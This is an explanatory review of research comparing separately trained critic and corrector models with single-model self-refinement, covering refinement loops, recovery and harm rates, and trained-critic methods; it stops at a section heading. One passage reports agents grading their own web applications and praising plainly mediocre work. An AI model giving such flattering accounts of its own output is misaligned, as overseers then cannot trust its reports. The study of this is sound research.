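# Separately trained critics and single-model self-refinement in language models

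## How a refinement loop works and what "separate" can mean

A large language model's first answer is often not the best one it could give. One common remedy is to criticize and rewrite the answer before anyone uses it. The same model can do all of this, which researchers call self-refinement or self-correction, or a second model can do the criticism, the rewriting or both.

Researchers disagree about whether a second model is worth training. Some train a separate critic or corrector. Others use one model, which they either prompt or train to criticise and correct its own work. Still others think the choice of critic matters less than whether the critic has information the first model lacked, such as the result of running code.

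### The loop and its roles

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known proposal for doing everything with one prompted model, explains the idea with an email. Someone who needs a file from a colleague writes "Send me the data ASAP", rereads it, sees that it is rude, and changes it to a polite request that greets the colleague by name. A language model can do the same in three steps. It first writes a draft from the instruction. It then writes a critique based on the instruction and the draft, perhaps that the tone is curt and the message lacks a greeting. Finally, it writes a revision based on the draft and the critique. The surrounding program can repeat the critique and revision until it meets a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds or a critique that lists nothing to fix.

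The generator is the model that writes the first answer. A critic comments on an answer without rewriting it, and a corrector rewrites an answer, with or without a critique. A refinement loop repeats this whole cycle until a stopping rule ends it. Generator, critic and corrector are roles, and one model can fill all three.

Terms for the parts of the loop vary. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey, divides it into initial response, feedback and refinement. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists "critic model" and "refine model" among the terms in use. Some systems skip the critique and ask for a new answer straight away, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement. This saves a model call, but when such a revision goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether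 the model missed the error or noticed it and failed to fix it.

### Four meanings of "separate"

Researchers who report a benefit from a "separate" critic use the word in different senses. In the weakest sense, the critic is a prompted critic, which has its own instructions but shares the generator's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic, which develops Claude, described a system of this kind in which one Claude agent built web applications and another graded them. Agents that graded their own work praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. Splitting the roles did not eliminate the leniency, but the engineer found it far easier to make a stand-alone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own output. The engineer did all of the tuning in the evaluator's prompt, over several rounds of reading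 its logs and looking for judgements to correct. The evaluator could also click through the running application, so the results do not isolate the effect of splitting the roles.

A critic can also have a separate context (all the text a model has in front of it when it writes). The critic then sees the finished answer but not the conversation or reasoning that led to it. This may help because *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct an error more often when it appears in text from outside than when the same error appears in their own output.

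The evidence from actual reviewing is thinner. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in that original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh session's score.

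Using separate weights is a bigger step, since a different model does the reviewing. That model need not be trained as a critic. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave 100 olympiad mathematics problems to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and passed the same solutions to several off-the-shelf reviewers. The generator got 52 right without review, 58 after reviewing its own work, and 64 after review by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from a different family. Only the rise from 52 to 64 was statistically significant, and the pilot was too small to establish that the outside reviewer was better than self-review.

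Even a clear win for an outside model would not show why it won. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up on the same 150 planted errors, found that one fresh-session review by Claude plus one by another company's model caught 56.7% of them, against 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come mostly from that model's ability rather than from its being different. A lightweight outside reviewer scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. A trained critic adds another difference, because its weights have been updated to make its comments accurate or useful.

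Finally, the second model may exist only during training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek used grades from human experts to train a verifier that scores mathematical proofs. They then used the verifier's scores as the reward in training a model to write proofs. The verifier also judged how well the model assessed its own proofs, which determined about a quarter of the reward. After training, a single model could write a proof, grade it and revise it until it gave itself full marks or ran out of attempts.

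*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's critiques only during training. One of its methods trains the model to produce on its first attempt the kind of answer it gave after reading a critique. Another trains the model to predict the critique, so that it can act as its own critic after training. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also takes this second approach.

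The dispute is about whether it is worth running a second model, with separate weights trained to criticise or correct, while the system is in use. A single model can also use a separate prompt and a fresh context, which requires an extra call. Critics used only during training are an intermediate case, because developers have to build a second model but don't have to run it after training.

If a trained critic beats a model that reviewed its own answer in the same conversation, the result does not show that training the critic made the difference, because the prompt and context changed along with the weights. A fairer baseline is the untrained model with a good critic's prompt and a clean context.

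### Intrinsic self-correction and oracle feedback

Experiments also differ in whether the loop uses the correct answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for the case in which a model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether that answer is right. Oracle feedback draws on the correct answer, though it need not give a hint about the solution. In earlier experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined, the stopping rule used the correct answer. The program checked each answer against the answer key and sent only the wrong ones back for revision.

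Including the answer key in the loop makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. With the key, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it.

The method is flawed whichever model is used, so it doesn't matter that GPT-3.5 is long out of date. When the answer key prevents right answers from being revised, accuracy cannot fall. Even a program that guessed again at random each time the key marked it wrong would appear to correct itself steadily on a multiple-choice test. Such results measure how much revision could help if somebody already knew which answers needed it. They don't show intrinsic self-correction, because the key identifies the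 errors for the model. Kamoi and colleagues call such set-ups unrealistic. They also warn that needlessly weak first answers can exaggerate the benefit of a loop, for instance when the corrector is given information that the generator could have used too.

Some refinement loops involve neither intrinsic self-correction nor oracle feedback. Huang and colleagues count comments from another model as external feedback, so a loop with a separately trained critic is not intrinsic self-correction by their definition. It doesn't use oracle feedback either, provided the critic has no access to the answer key when it comments. The same is true of loops that use web searches or a program's error messages. These sources are available in real use, and it is fair to let a system use them as long as the resulting improvement is not credited to the model alone.

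### Counting repairs and damage

On tasks with right and wrong answers, a round of revision can do only two things to accuracy. It can turn wrong answers right or right answers wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. If A is the accuracy before revision, then the recovery rate applies to the fraction 1 − A and the harm rate to the fraction A:

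change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026), a study of intrinsic self-correction in 29 open-weight models, sets out this identity and gives the counts needed to work through it. The counts below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
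|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |
| Total | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

The model starts with 230 right answers out of 1,319 (17.4%) and ends with 567 (43.0%). The recovery rate is 381 out of 1,089, about 35.0%, and the harm rate is 44 out of 230, about 19.1%. The identity then gives 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191 = 0.289 − 0.033, a gain of about 25.5 percentage points. The harm rate takes only about 3.3 points off the gain because the model started with so few right answers. That low start probably reflects the way the model had to answer as much as its arithmetic, since a model of similar size in the same study that writes out its reasoning first began at 72%.

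Now suppose the two rates stay fixed while the starting accuracy changes. At 50% the same loop would add about 8 points. At 80% it would cost about 8, and at 90% nearly 14. Gains and losses cancel where (1 − A) × recovery rate equals A × harm rate, so the break-even accuracy is

recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate)

which here is 0.350 ÷ 0.541, or about 65%. The figure is rough even on its own terms. With only 230 right answers to go on, Zhang puts the harm rate somewhere between 14.2% and 24.3%, which alone would move the break-even point anywhere from about 59% to 71%.

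It is also only an illustration, since a more accurate model will usually have different rates. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with reasoning training, began at about 80% on the same problems. With Llama's rates, it would have lost 8 points, but its actual recovery rate was 48.1% and its harm rate was 4.2%, and it gained 6.5 points. High initial accuracy still makes gains harder. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet it lost 1.1 points because 89% of its answers were initially right.

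Running the loop for longer does not solve this problem. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that if both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges to the break-even point, whatever the starting accuracy. Their theory builds on the four-way count of outcomes in their earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). With the Llama rates, a model that began at 17.4% would climb to 43%, 55% and 60% over three rounds and level off near 65%, while one that began at 90% would fall towards the same level. In five-round tests on models from 2023 and 2024, measured accuracy closely followed the predictions.

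The same formula shows how much an answer key inflates accuracy. The key sets the harm rate to zero, which raises the limit to 100% for any recovery rate above zero. With Llama's recovery rate unchanged, five rounds would raise its accuracy from 17.4% to about 90%.

A trained critic can therefore help by finding more errors or by raising fewer false alarms, and false alarms matter relatively more as generators improve. At a starting accuracy of 90%, a one-point change in the harm rate affects final accuracy nine times as much as a one-point change in the recovery rate. False alarms already mattered in Tanveer's pilot, where the generator began at 52%. Self-review repaired 9 wrong answers and spoiled 3 right ones, while the outside reviewer led to 12 repairs and spoiled none. Self-review had caught more of the errors, 85% against 56%, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers, while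 the outside reviewer rejected one. In 15 of those 18 cases the generator, acting as corrector, ignored the critique and kept its answer. In the other three it changed a right answer to a wrong one. Had it followed the critique in all 18 cases, accuracy would have ended below the initial 52%, so a low harm rate can come from a corrector that ignores critiques as easily as from a good critic.

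## The case for training a separate corrector

Some language models are so large that retraining them for one task costs too much, and customers who use a model through a company's interface often cannot change its weights. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, proposed leaving such a generator unchanged and training a second model, which can be much smaller, to fix its drafts. They called the method Self-Correction, although the generator and the corrector have separate weights.

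The proposal also depends on drafts being worth keeping. A generator asked to use five given words in a sentence may use only four, and a generated program may follow the right plan but miss a step. Generating a new answer discards the part that was right. If repairing a draft is easier than writing a good answer from scratch, a small model may be able to repair the work of a large one.

For a prompt x, the generator writes a draft y₀ with probability p₀(y₀ | x), and the corrector turns that draft into y with probability pθ(y | y₀, x). The probability that the whole system produces y is a sum over all possible drafts:

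p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) × pθ(y | y₀, x)

Training changes only θ, the corrector's weights. The basic version doesn't use a critique. The corrector can also revise its own revisions over further rounds.

### How the corrector learns

No existing dataset pairs a generator's drafts with corrected versions, so the algorithm has to build one. It needs a set of training prompts and a scoring function v, which assigns a number to any output.

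1. The generator writes many outputs for each prompt, and the scoring function rates them. In maths, the score is 1 if a program prints the right answer and 0 otherwise.
2. The algorithm pairs outputs for the same prompt that have different scores. The lower-scoring one serves as the draft y and the higher-scoring one as the correction y′.
3. It draws pairs at random, favouring those with a large gain in score and a close resemblance between draft and correction.
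4. The corrector trains on these pairs, learning to write y′ when given x and y.
5. The corrector revises outputs from the pool. The algorithm scores the results, adds them to the pool and returns to step 2.

The rule for drawing pairs in step 3 is

P(x, y, y′) ∝ exp(α × [v(y′) − v(y)] + β × s(y, y′)) ÷ Z(y)

Here s measures similarity, which Welleck and colleagues calculated by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The developer chooses α and β to set how much gain and similarity count. Z(y) is the total weight of the corrections available for draft y, so a draft with many better alternatives does not crowd out other drafts.

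Suppose the task is to write a sentence with the words "dog", "park", "bench" and "sit", and the score is the share of the four words that appear. The draft is "A dog is in the park", which scores 0.5. Another output, "A bench stands by the lake", scores only 0.25 and cannot serve as its correction. Three others can. With invented similarities, and with α and β both set to 4, the rule gives these chances:

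| Possible correction | Score | Similarity | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog sits in the park | 0.75 | 0.9 | exp(1.0 + 3.6) ≈ 99 | 33% |
| A dog sits on a bench in the park | 1.00 | 0.8 | exp(2.0 + 3.2) ≈ 181 | 59% |
| Two friends sit on a park bench and throw sticks for a dog | 1.00 | 0.3 | exp(2.0 + 1.2) ≈ 25 | 8% |

If β were zero, the last two sentences would each have a 42% chance of being picked, and the corrector would often practise replacing the draft instead of repairing it. In maths, every pair goes from 0 to 1, so the gain is the same for all corrections and cancels out. Only similarity then affects which correction the rule picks.

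### Results from 2022

The maths experiments used GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, small by today's standards. The generator was a copy fine-tuned to answer word problems by writing short Python programs. The corrector started from the same fine-tuned weights and revised each draft once. Welleck and colleagues reported accuracy both when it revised every draft and when it revised only the drafts that were wrong according to the answer key. The difference between the two is the share of problems where the corrector turned a right answer into a wrong one, so these figures also give the recovery and harm rates in the last two columns. The mixed set combines MultiArith with three other collections of arithmetic problems.

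| Problems | Generator alone | Every draft revised | Only wrong drafts revised | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.00% | 98.33% | 99.17% | 98% | 1% |
| Mixed arithmetic | 49.02% | 73.53% | 78.24% | 57% | 10% |
| GSM8K | 8.57% | 21.26% | 24.22% | 17% | 35% |

The gains in the "every draft revised" column did not depend on the answer key. On GSM8K, the corrector made about a third of the right answers wrong, but accuracy still more than doubled because the generator started far below the break-even accuracy. At these rates, the corrector would break even, making as many answers wrong as it fixed, if the generator started at about 33%.

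The pairing rule probably contributed to the damage. When the only scores are 0 and 1, every draft in the training pairs is wrong, so the pairs contain no examples of leaving a correct program unchanged.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from correcting. The corrector had more training than the generator, including practice on correct programs found by sampling, and it could in principle ignore the draft and solve the problem from scratch. Some evidence suggests that extra programs alone would not have been enough. In earlier work that Welleck and colleagues cite for comparison, a GPT-Neo model twice the size scored 18.80% on GSM8K, and training it on additional programs it had sampled raised this only to 19.50%. Welleck and colleagues did not report a test of the corrector without a draft, which would have been more direct evidence.

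They did remove parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. When training pairs no longer had to go from a worse output to a better one, accuracy on the mixed arithmetic set fell from 78.24% to 62.35%. Choosing among the improving pairs at random, instead of by the formula, lowered accuracy by only about one point. Without exploration (step 5), accuracy fell from 99.17% to 89.20% on MultiArith and from 23.96% to 17.60% on GSM8K. Even the corrector whose training did not favor improvements scored 13 points above the generator's 49.02% on the mixed set. The full method's scores suggest that these tests used the answer key to revise only wrong drafts, so almost half of its gain on that set may come from getting a second try at wrong answers without the risk of changing right ones.

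The toxicity experiment did not need reference answers. GPT-2 Large, an older model, continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and a second copy trained as a corrector revised each continuation up to three times. The probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.026, with little loss of fluency. Quark, the best of the methods that retrained the generator, reached 0.035.

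The training scores and the evaluation scores came from the same automatic toxicity rater, so part of the drop in toxicity may reflect the corrector's fit to that rater. Quark had the same advantage, so comparing the corrector with Quark is fairer than judging it by the drop alone. The task is also lenient, because any inoffensive continuation counts as a success. In one example from the paper, the corrector replaced a string of insults about the Trump administration with a remark about a trade agreement, which would be a poor correction if the answer's content mattered.

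### Correcting a much larger model

The case for a small corrector is strongest if developers can train it once with a small generator and then use it with a much larger one. Welleck and colleagues tested this by giving a maths corrector trained on GPT-Neo's drafts the drafts of GPT-3 Instruct, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-Neo. The corrector raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36.8% to 45.0%. A corrector trained on GPT-3 Instruct's own drafts reached 45.9%, only 0.9 percentage points higher.

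But this test used oracle feedback, since the corrector revised only answers known to be wrong. The rise to 45.0% means it fixed about 13% of GPT-3 Instruct's wrong answers. If it had also revised the right answers and made more than 22% of them wrong, the gain would have disappeared. It had made 35% of GPT-Neo's right answers wrong. The rate for GPT-3 Instruct could have been lower, since its programs may have looked different from GPT-Neo's, but Welleck and colleagues did not report it.

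The swap worked better for toxicity, where the corrector revised every output. A corrector trained with GPT-2 Large cut toxicity from 0.182 to 0.025 for GPT-3 and from 0.275 to 0.023 for GPT-3 Instruct. So a small corrector can improve a much larger model's outputs without an answer key, at least when the property is simple enough for a small model to recognise.

The method also has drawbacks that prompting avoids. Training requires a scoring function, such as known answers for maths problems or an automatic rater for toxicity. Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no obvious equivalent. Because the corrector learns to raise one particular score, each new task also needs a new corrector. Welleck and colleagues trained separate correctors for solving maths problems, writing sentences that include required words, and reducing toxicity.

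### Learning from edits and deciding when to revise

A corrector can learn without a scoring function by training on edits people have already made. In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about five million Wikipedia edits, using the editors' comments as instructions. For text without an edit history, they trained another version of the model to generate a plausible earlier draft from a finished text. Each draft, paired with its finished text, gave the editing model a new training example.

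PEER follows instructions, so one model can handle many editing tasks. On six of them it averaged 43.6, against 39.4 for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, on a measure that compares a model's additions and deletions with those of human editors. Nearly all of that lead came from removing biased wording from Wikipedia sentences. Without that task the averages are 41.0 and 40.5, and InstructGPT was ahead on grammar, simplification and general polishing. Three rounds of editing raised PEER's simplification score from 33.2 to 36.1 but lowered its score for removing bias from 56.6 to 45.2.

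Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, returned to maths and directly examined how correction can turn right answers into wrong ones. They trained correctors from Meta's Llama 2 on pairs of wrong and right solutions, much as Welleck and colleagues had. A "global" corrector received only the question and the draft. A "local" one also received a marker that another trained model had placed at the first wrong step. To train that model, they counted a step as sound if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

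The global corrector based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama fixed 28% of wrong GSM8K drafts, but when it revised every draft, overall accuracy rose by at most one point. The generator had got 53% of the problems right, so the corrector must have made nearly a quarter of those correct drafts wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version lowered overall accuracy. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the correctors had learned how to revise drafts but not when to revise them.

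To fix this, they used a reward model, trained to predict whether an answer is correct, to choose among the draft, the global revision and the local revision. This raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. Only part of the gain came from having three candidates, because using the reward model to choose among three fresh answers scored up to nine points lower. The two correctors also fixed partly different sets of problems. Each fixed about 28% of the wrong drafts, and 41% were fixed by at least one of them. A trained corrector can therefore be useful even when the generator is right half the time, but in this case it needed a reward model to choose between the drafts and the revisions.

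### Trained correctors since then

Another remedy is to train the corrector to copy good answers. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a small model to reproduce answers unchanged, then trained it on answers that people and stronger models had revised to be more helpful, harmless and honest, or left alone if they already met that standard. They trained this corrector once and attached it to 11 generators, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On their measures, the 7-billion-parameter version improved GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and its harmlessness by 26.9%, but slightly reduced its truthfulness. Prompting GPT-4 to criticise itself improved helpfulness more (26.6%) and harmlessness less (15.3%). Ji and colleagues showed that one corrector can serve many generators, but not that it beats a strong model's own revisions on every measure.

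A corrector of this kind cannot start until the draft is complete, so the user waits longer to see any text. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) criticises this delay and the risk of errors on unfamiliar inputs. *Stream Aligner* (2025) has the corrector copy or rewrite one sentence at a time. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) removes the draft step by keeping the generator frozen and adding a trained module, less than 1% of the generator's size, that adjusts the scores for each next word as the generator writes. But the module has to read the generator's internal state, so it cannot help customers who can only send prompts to a closed model, and those customers were a large part of the original case for a separate corrector.

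Small trained correctors have also done well where a program can report what went wrong. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,000 broken proofs by damaging correct ones written for the proof checker Lean, then trained models to repair them using Lean's error messages. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model repaired 27.4% of the test proofs, up from 1.1%. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialist model eight times its size, repaired 26.8% with one attempt per proof, although developers normally let it make several. The test used only broken proofs, which is not a flaw here as it was in the GPT-3 swap test, because Lean also identifies broken proofs in real use.

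The small model's overall advantage came from proofs in which a program had swapped one theorem or proof command for another. It did worse than the larger prover when a language model had written the faulty part, repairing 16.0% of single-line errors and 13.2% of longer ones, against 28.5% and 32.6% for the larger prover. Those errors are probably closer to the ones a corrector would meet in practice.

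Elsewhere, generators are starting to do the correcting themselves. Translation researchers have long trained separate models to fix the output of translation systems. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) found that general-purpose models can now match human editors at this task with a simple prompt. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation model that also learned to repair drafts, from examples edited by a stronger model. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), a prompted corrector repairs a model's programs during that model's training. The corrector receives each program's test score and instructions to copy fully correct programs exactly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) considered the usual need for several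 models or a stronger one a shortcoming, and trained a single model to correct itself.

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the generator, the critic and the corrector one at a time, using prompted models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On a task of speeding up programs, changing the corrector's size moved the success rate by as much as 50 points, compared with only 4 for the critic. On a scheduling task, the ranges were 32 and 9 points. A corrector that was too small could leave answers worse than the first draft. None of these correctors had special training, so the results don't contradict the gains that Welleck and colleagues found. But they do suggest that training must overcome a large disadvantage when a small model rewrites a large one's work, and that a small model may be better suited to criticising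 it.

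## The case for training a separate critic

A model that is too small to rewrite a larger model's answer may still be able to point out what is wrong with it. From 2023, researchers increasingly trained the second model to do only that. It writes comments, and the generator, usually frozen, revises its own draft. If y₀ is the draft, c a critique and y the revision, then

p(y | x, y₀) = Σ Qθ(c | x, y₀) × π(y | x, y₀, c)

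where the sum runs over all possible critiques. Training changes only θ, the weights of the critic Q. The generator π stays as it is, so the critic can affect the answer only through what it writes.

### Reasons for training the critic

Supporters of separate critics argue that language models can revise well but seldom get useful feedback. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 sort lists of words alphabetically, and it got 63.7% of them right. Its accuracy rose to 75.9% when it revised using reference critiques, which correctly state the error, but fell to 21.6% when it revised using its own critiques. For another version of GPT-3, revising with its own critiques lowered accuracy less, from 63.6% to 58.6%.

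In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this problem the feedback bottleneck. Good feedback has to separate right answers from wrong ones and suggest a workable fix. A numerical score doesn't show what to change, and an error message shows where a program failed but often not why. In their tests, Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model, solved 7.88% of the CodeContests competition problems. Revising with the raw test results raised this to 8.97%. When the model wrote a critique based on those results before revising, it reached 11.76%.

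A critic can also be small, since noticing that a word is missing from a sorted list takes less skill than sorting it. Akyürek and colleagues' critic had 770 million parameters, less than 1/200 the size of GPT-3. The critic and GPT-3 exchanged only text, so the approach works with models whose weights outsiders cannot change.

Finally, people can read a critique and check it, overrule it or write a better one. But training a critic to improve results does not guarantee that its comments stay readable. Akyürek and colleagues found that nearly all of their critic's comments on sorting and planning were grammatical, but its comments on summaries were often repetitive or just requests for a better answer.

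### The first trained critics

In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) made training data by introducing errors into correct reasoning. For maths word problems, a program altered the correct equation by swapping a number, changing an operator or removing one. It labelled each altered equation with the error's type and location, and a template turned the label into a comment such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". A 220-million-parameter model learned to produce these comments, or "No hint" when it found no error.

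They then attached the critic to GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT without changing either model's weights. The table gives accuracy on two sets of maths word problems. The majority vote takes the most common of several answers from the model.

| | SVAMP, GPT-3.5 | SVAMP, ChatGPT | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 67.1% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 74.1% |
| Self-Refine | 67.6% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 74.7% |
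| Trained critic | 70.6% | 71.4% | 66.2% | 75.9% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 70.4% | 65.5% | 76.1% |
| Majority vote and trained critic | 72.1% | 72.5% | 67.2% | 78.1% |

In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) interpret the separate critic's gain over self-critique as evidence that feedback quality is the main bottleneck. The gain is real but small, and a majority vote with no critic did nearly as well. Adding the critic to the vote improved on the vote alone by 1.7 to 2.6 points.

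On 500 test cases per task, the trained critic gave exactly the right comment on 69.5% of maths equations, against 63.5% for GPT-3.5 given a few examples. On artificial logic puzzles, the figures were 95.5% and 34.5%. GPT-3.5 was good at recognising correct answers, so most of its errors came in describing mistakes. But the trained critic failed on equations with several mistakes, and each task needed a new critic with its own list of error types.

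Errors made by a program may also differ from the errors a generator really makes. Akyürek and colleagues ran into this with their sorting task. They first trained their critic on lists that a program had scrambled, and its comments lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 63.7% to 38.9%. They then continued with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The critic commented on a real GPT-3 draft, GPT-3 revised, and a program scored the revision:

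reward = 1 − (number of word edits needed ÷ length of the longer list)

Suppose the words are "mug", "greek", "book" and "house", and GPT-3 returns "book, greek, house". If the critic approves and GPT-3 changes nothing, the list still needs one edit, so the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the critic writes that "mug" is missing and GPT-3 adds it in the right place, the reward is 1.

This training raised accuracy from 38.9% to 66.1%, but the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" reached 65.9% without a critic. The critic did better over repeated rounds, where it led to up to seven more corrections, while the fixed instruction sometimes scrambled lists that were already right. The critic also had a clearer lead on planning everyday activities, where it closed about a quarter of the gap between the fixed instruction and human critiques. On a measure of word overlap with reference plans, the fixed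 instruction scored 15.8, the trained critic 22.1 and human critiques 40.7.

### Learning from test results

Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL, applies the same idea to programming. The critic and the frozen generator both start as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. In an earlier trial with untrained models of three sizes, pairing two 32-billion-parameter models raised the success rate most, by 50%. Of the three pairings with a critic smaller than its generator, one lowered the success rate by 9%, one left it unchanged and one raised it by 30%. These results are more mixed than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that a critic weaker than its generator usually does harm.

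During training, the critic first learns from critiques that the model wrote with access to the answers, and then from the success of its own critiques.

1. The generator attempts a problem, and a program runs the attempt against the problem's tests.
2. The model writes a critique after seeing a hint based on the results. The hint calls for brief approval if every test passed and a fresh start if every test failed. In between, it gives the error message and the failing test.
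3. The critic trains on these critiques with the hints removed. It has to learn to write from the code alone what the model wrote after seeing the results.
4. In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic writes several critiques of one attempt. The generator revises once for each, and a revision scores 1 if it passes all tests and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm compares each score with the others in its group:

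advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one critique out of four leads to a passing program, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the others get about −0.58. When all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and that attempt adds nothing to the critic's training. Training therefore concentrates on cases where the wording of the critique affects the result.

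Xie and colleagues report the shares of all problems where revision fixed a wrong solution or broke a right one. The recovery rates below are the share fixed divided by the share of first attempts that were wrong, and the harm rates are the share broken divided by the share that were right. Both are for one revision on CodeContests. The harm rates are rough because only 7.88% of first attempts were right.

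| Critic | Solved after revision | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 5.3% | 26% |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36% | 3.8% | 38% |
| CTRL, both stages | 11.76% | 5.1% | 11% |

Training on the written critiques made the critic better at judging code, but its comments also caused more correct programs to be broken during revision. Reinforcement learning then cut the rate of such harm by more than two-thirds. The resulting critic led to about as many repairs as GPT-4o and broke far fewer correct programs. It saw only the code, yet it matched the 11.76% success rate that the untrained model reached when it could see the test results. Its lead grew over five rounds, with a success rate of 16.24% compared with 12.48% for GPT-4o's critiques and 9.21% for the untrained model's.

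The trained critic also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o, on CodeContests. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of the problems at first and 25.45% after five rounds with the critic, while five rounds of its own critiques brought no gain. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer problems, training made the critic less useful to GPT-4o. After one revision, GPT-4o solved 33.39% with the trained critic, 34.82% with its own critiques and 35.36% with the critic's untrained version.

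### What to reward

A critic judges whether an answer is right and suggests what to change. Developers can reward it for accurate judgments, for suggestions that lead to successful revisions, or for both.

A critic that judges answers accurately may still do little to improve them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a critic on about 10,000 critiques that had reached the right verdict. On problems from AIME 2025, a hard American mathematics competition, the critic's verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% when the generator judged its own answers. Yet revising with the critic's feedback raised the generator's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and its advice was vague.

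Rewarding successful revisions seems the natural remedy, since success is what the developer wants. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three versions on grade-school maths:

- The critic scores 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The critic scores the change in correctness, so a repair earns 1, damage earns −1 and no change earns 0.
- The critic scores 1 for a repair, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the final answer is wrong.

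The first two versions made the critic too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but was not much better at getting wrong ones repaired. Their similar behavior is expected, because for any given draft they differ by a constant that the critique cannot affect. The third version made the critic too aggressive. It prompted more repairs but did not effectively reduce the number of right answers it spoiled.

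The third reward encourages false alarms. Suppose an objection leads the generator to repair 30% of wrong drafts and spoil 40% of right ones, while approval leaves the draft unchanged. If the draft has probability q of being right, objecting improves expected accuracy when 0.3 × (1 − q) is greater than 0.4 × q, or when q is below 43%. Under the third reward, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only 0.2, so objecting increases the critic's expected reward when 0.3 × (1 − q) is greater than 0.08 × q, or when q is below 79%. The critic therefore gains by objecting even to some drafts that it has good reason to think are right.

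The first reward has no such bias, but it trains judgement weakly because the critic's verdict affects the score only through the generator's response. If the critic rejects a correct answer and the generator keeps that answer anyway, the critic still receives the full reward. Xi and colleagues found that under all three rewards, the critic became better at judging either correct drafts or incorrect ones and worse at judging the other kind.

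### Critique-RL's two stages

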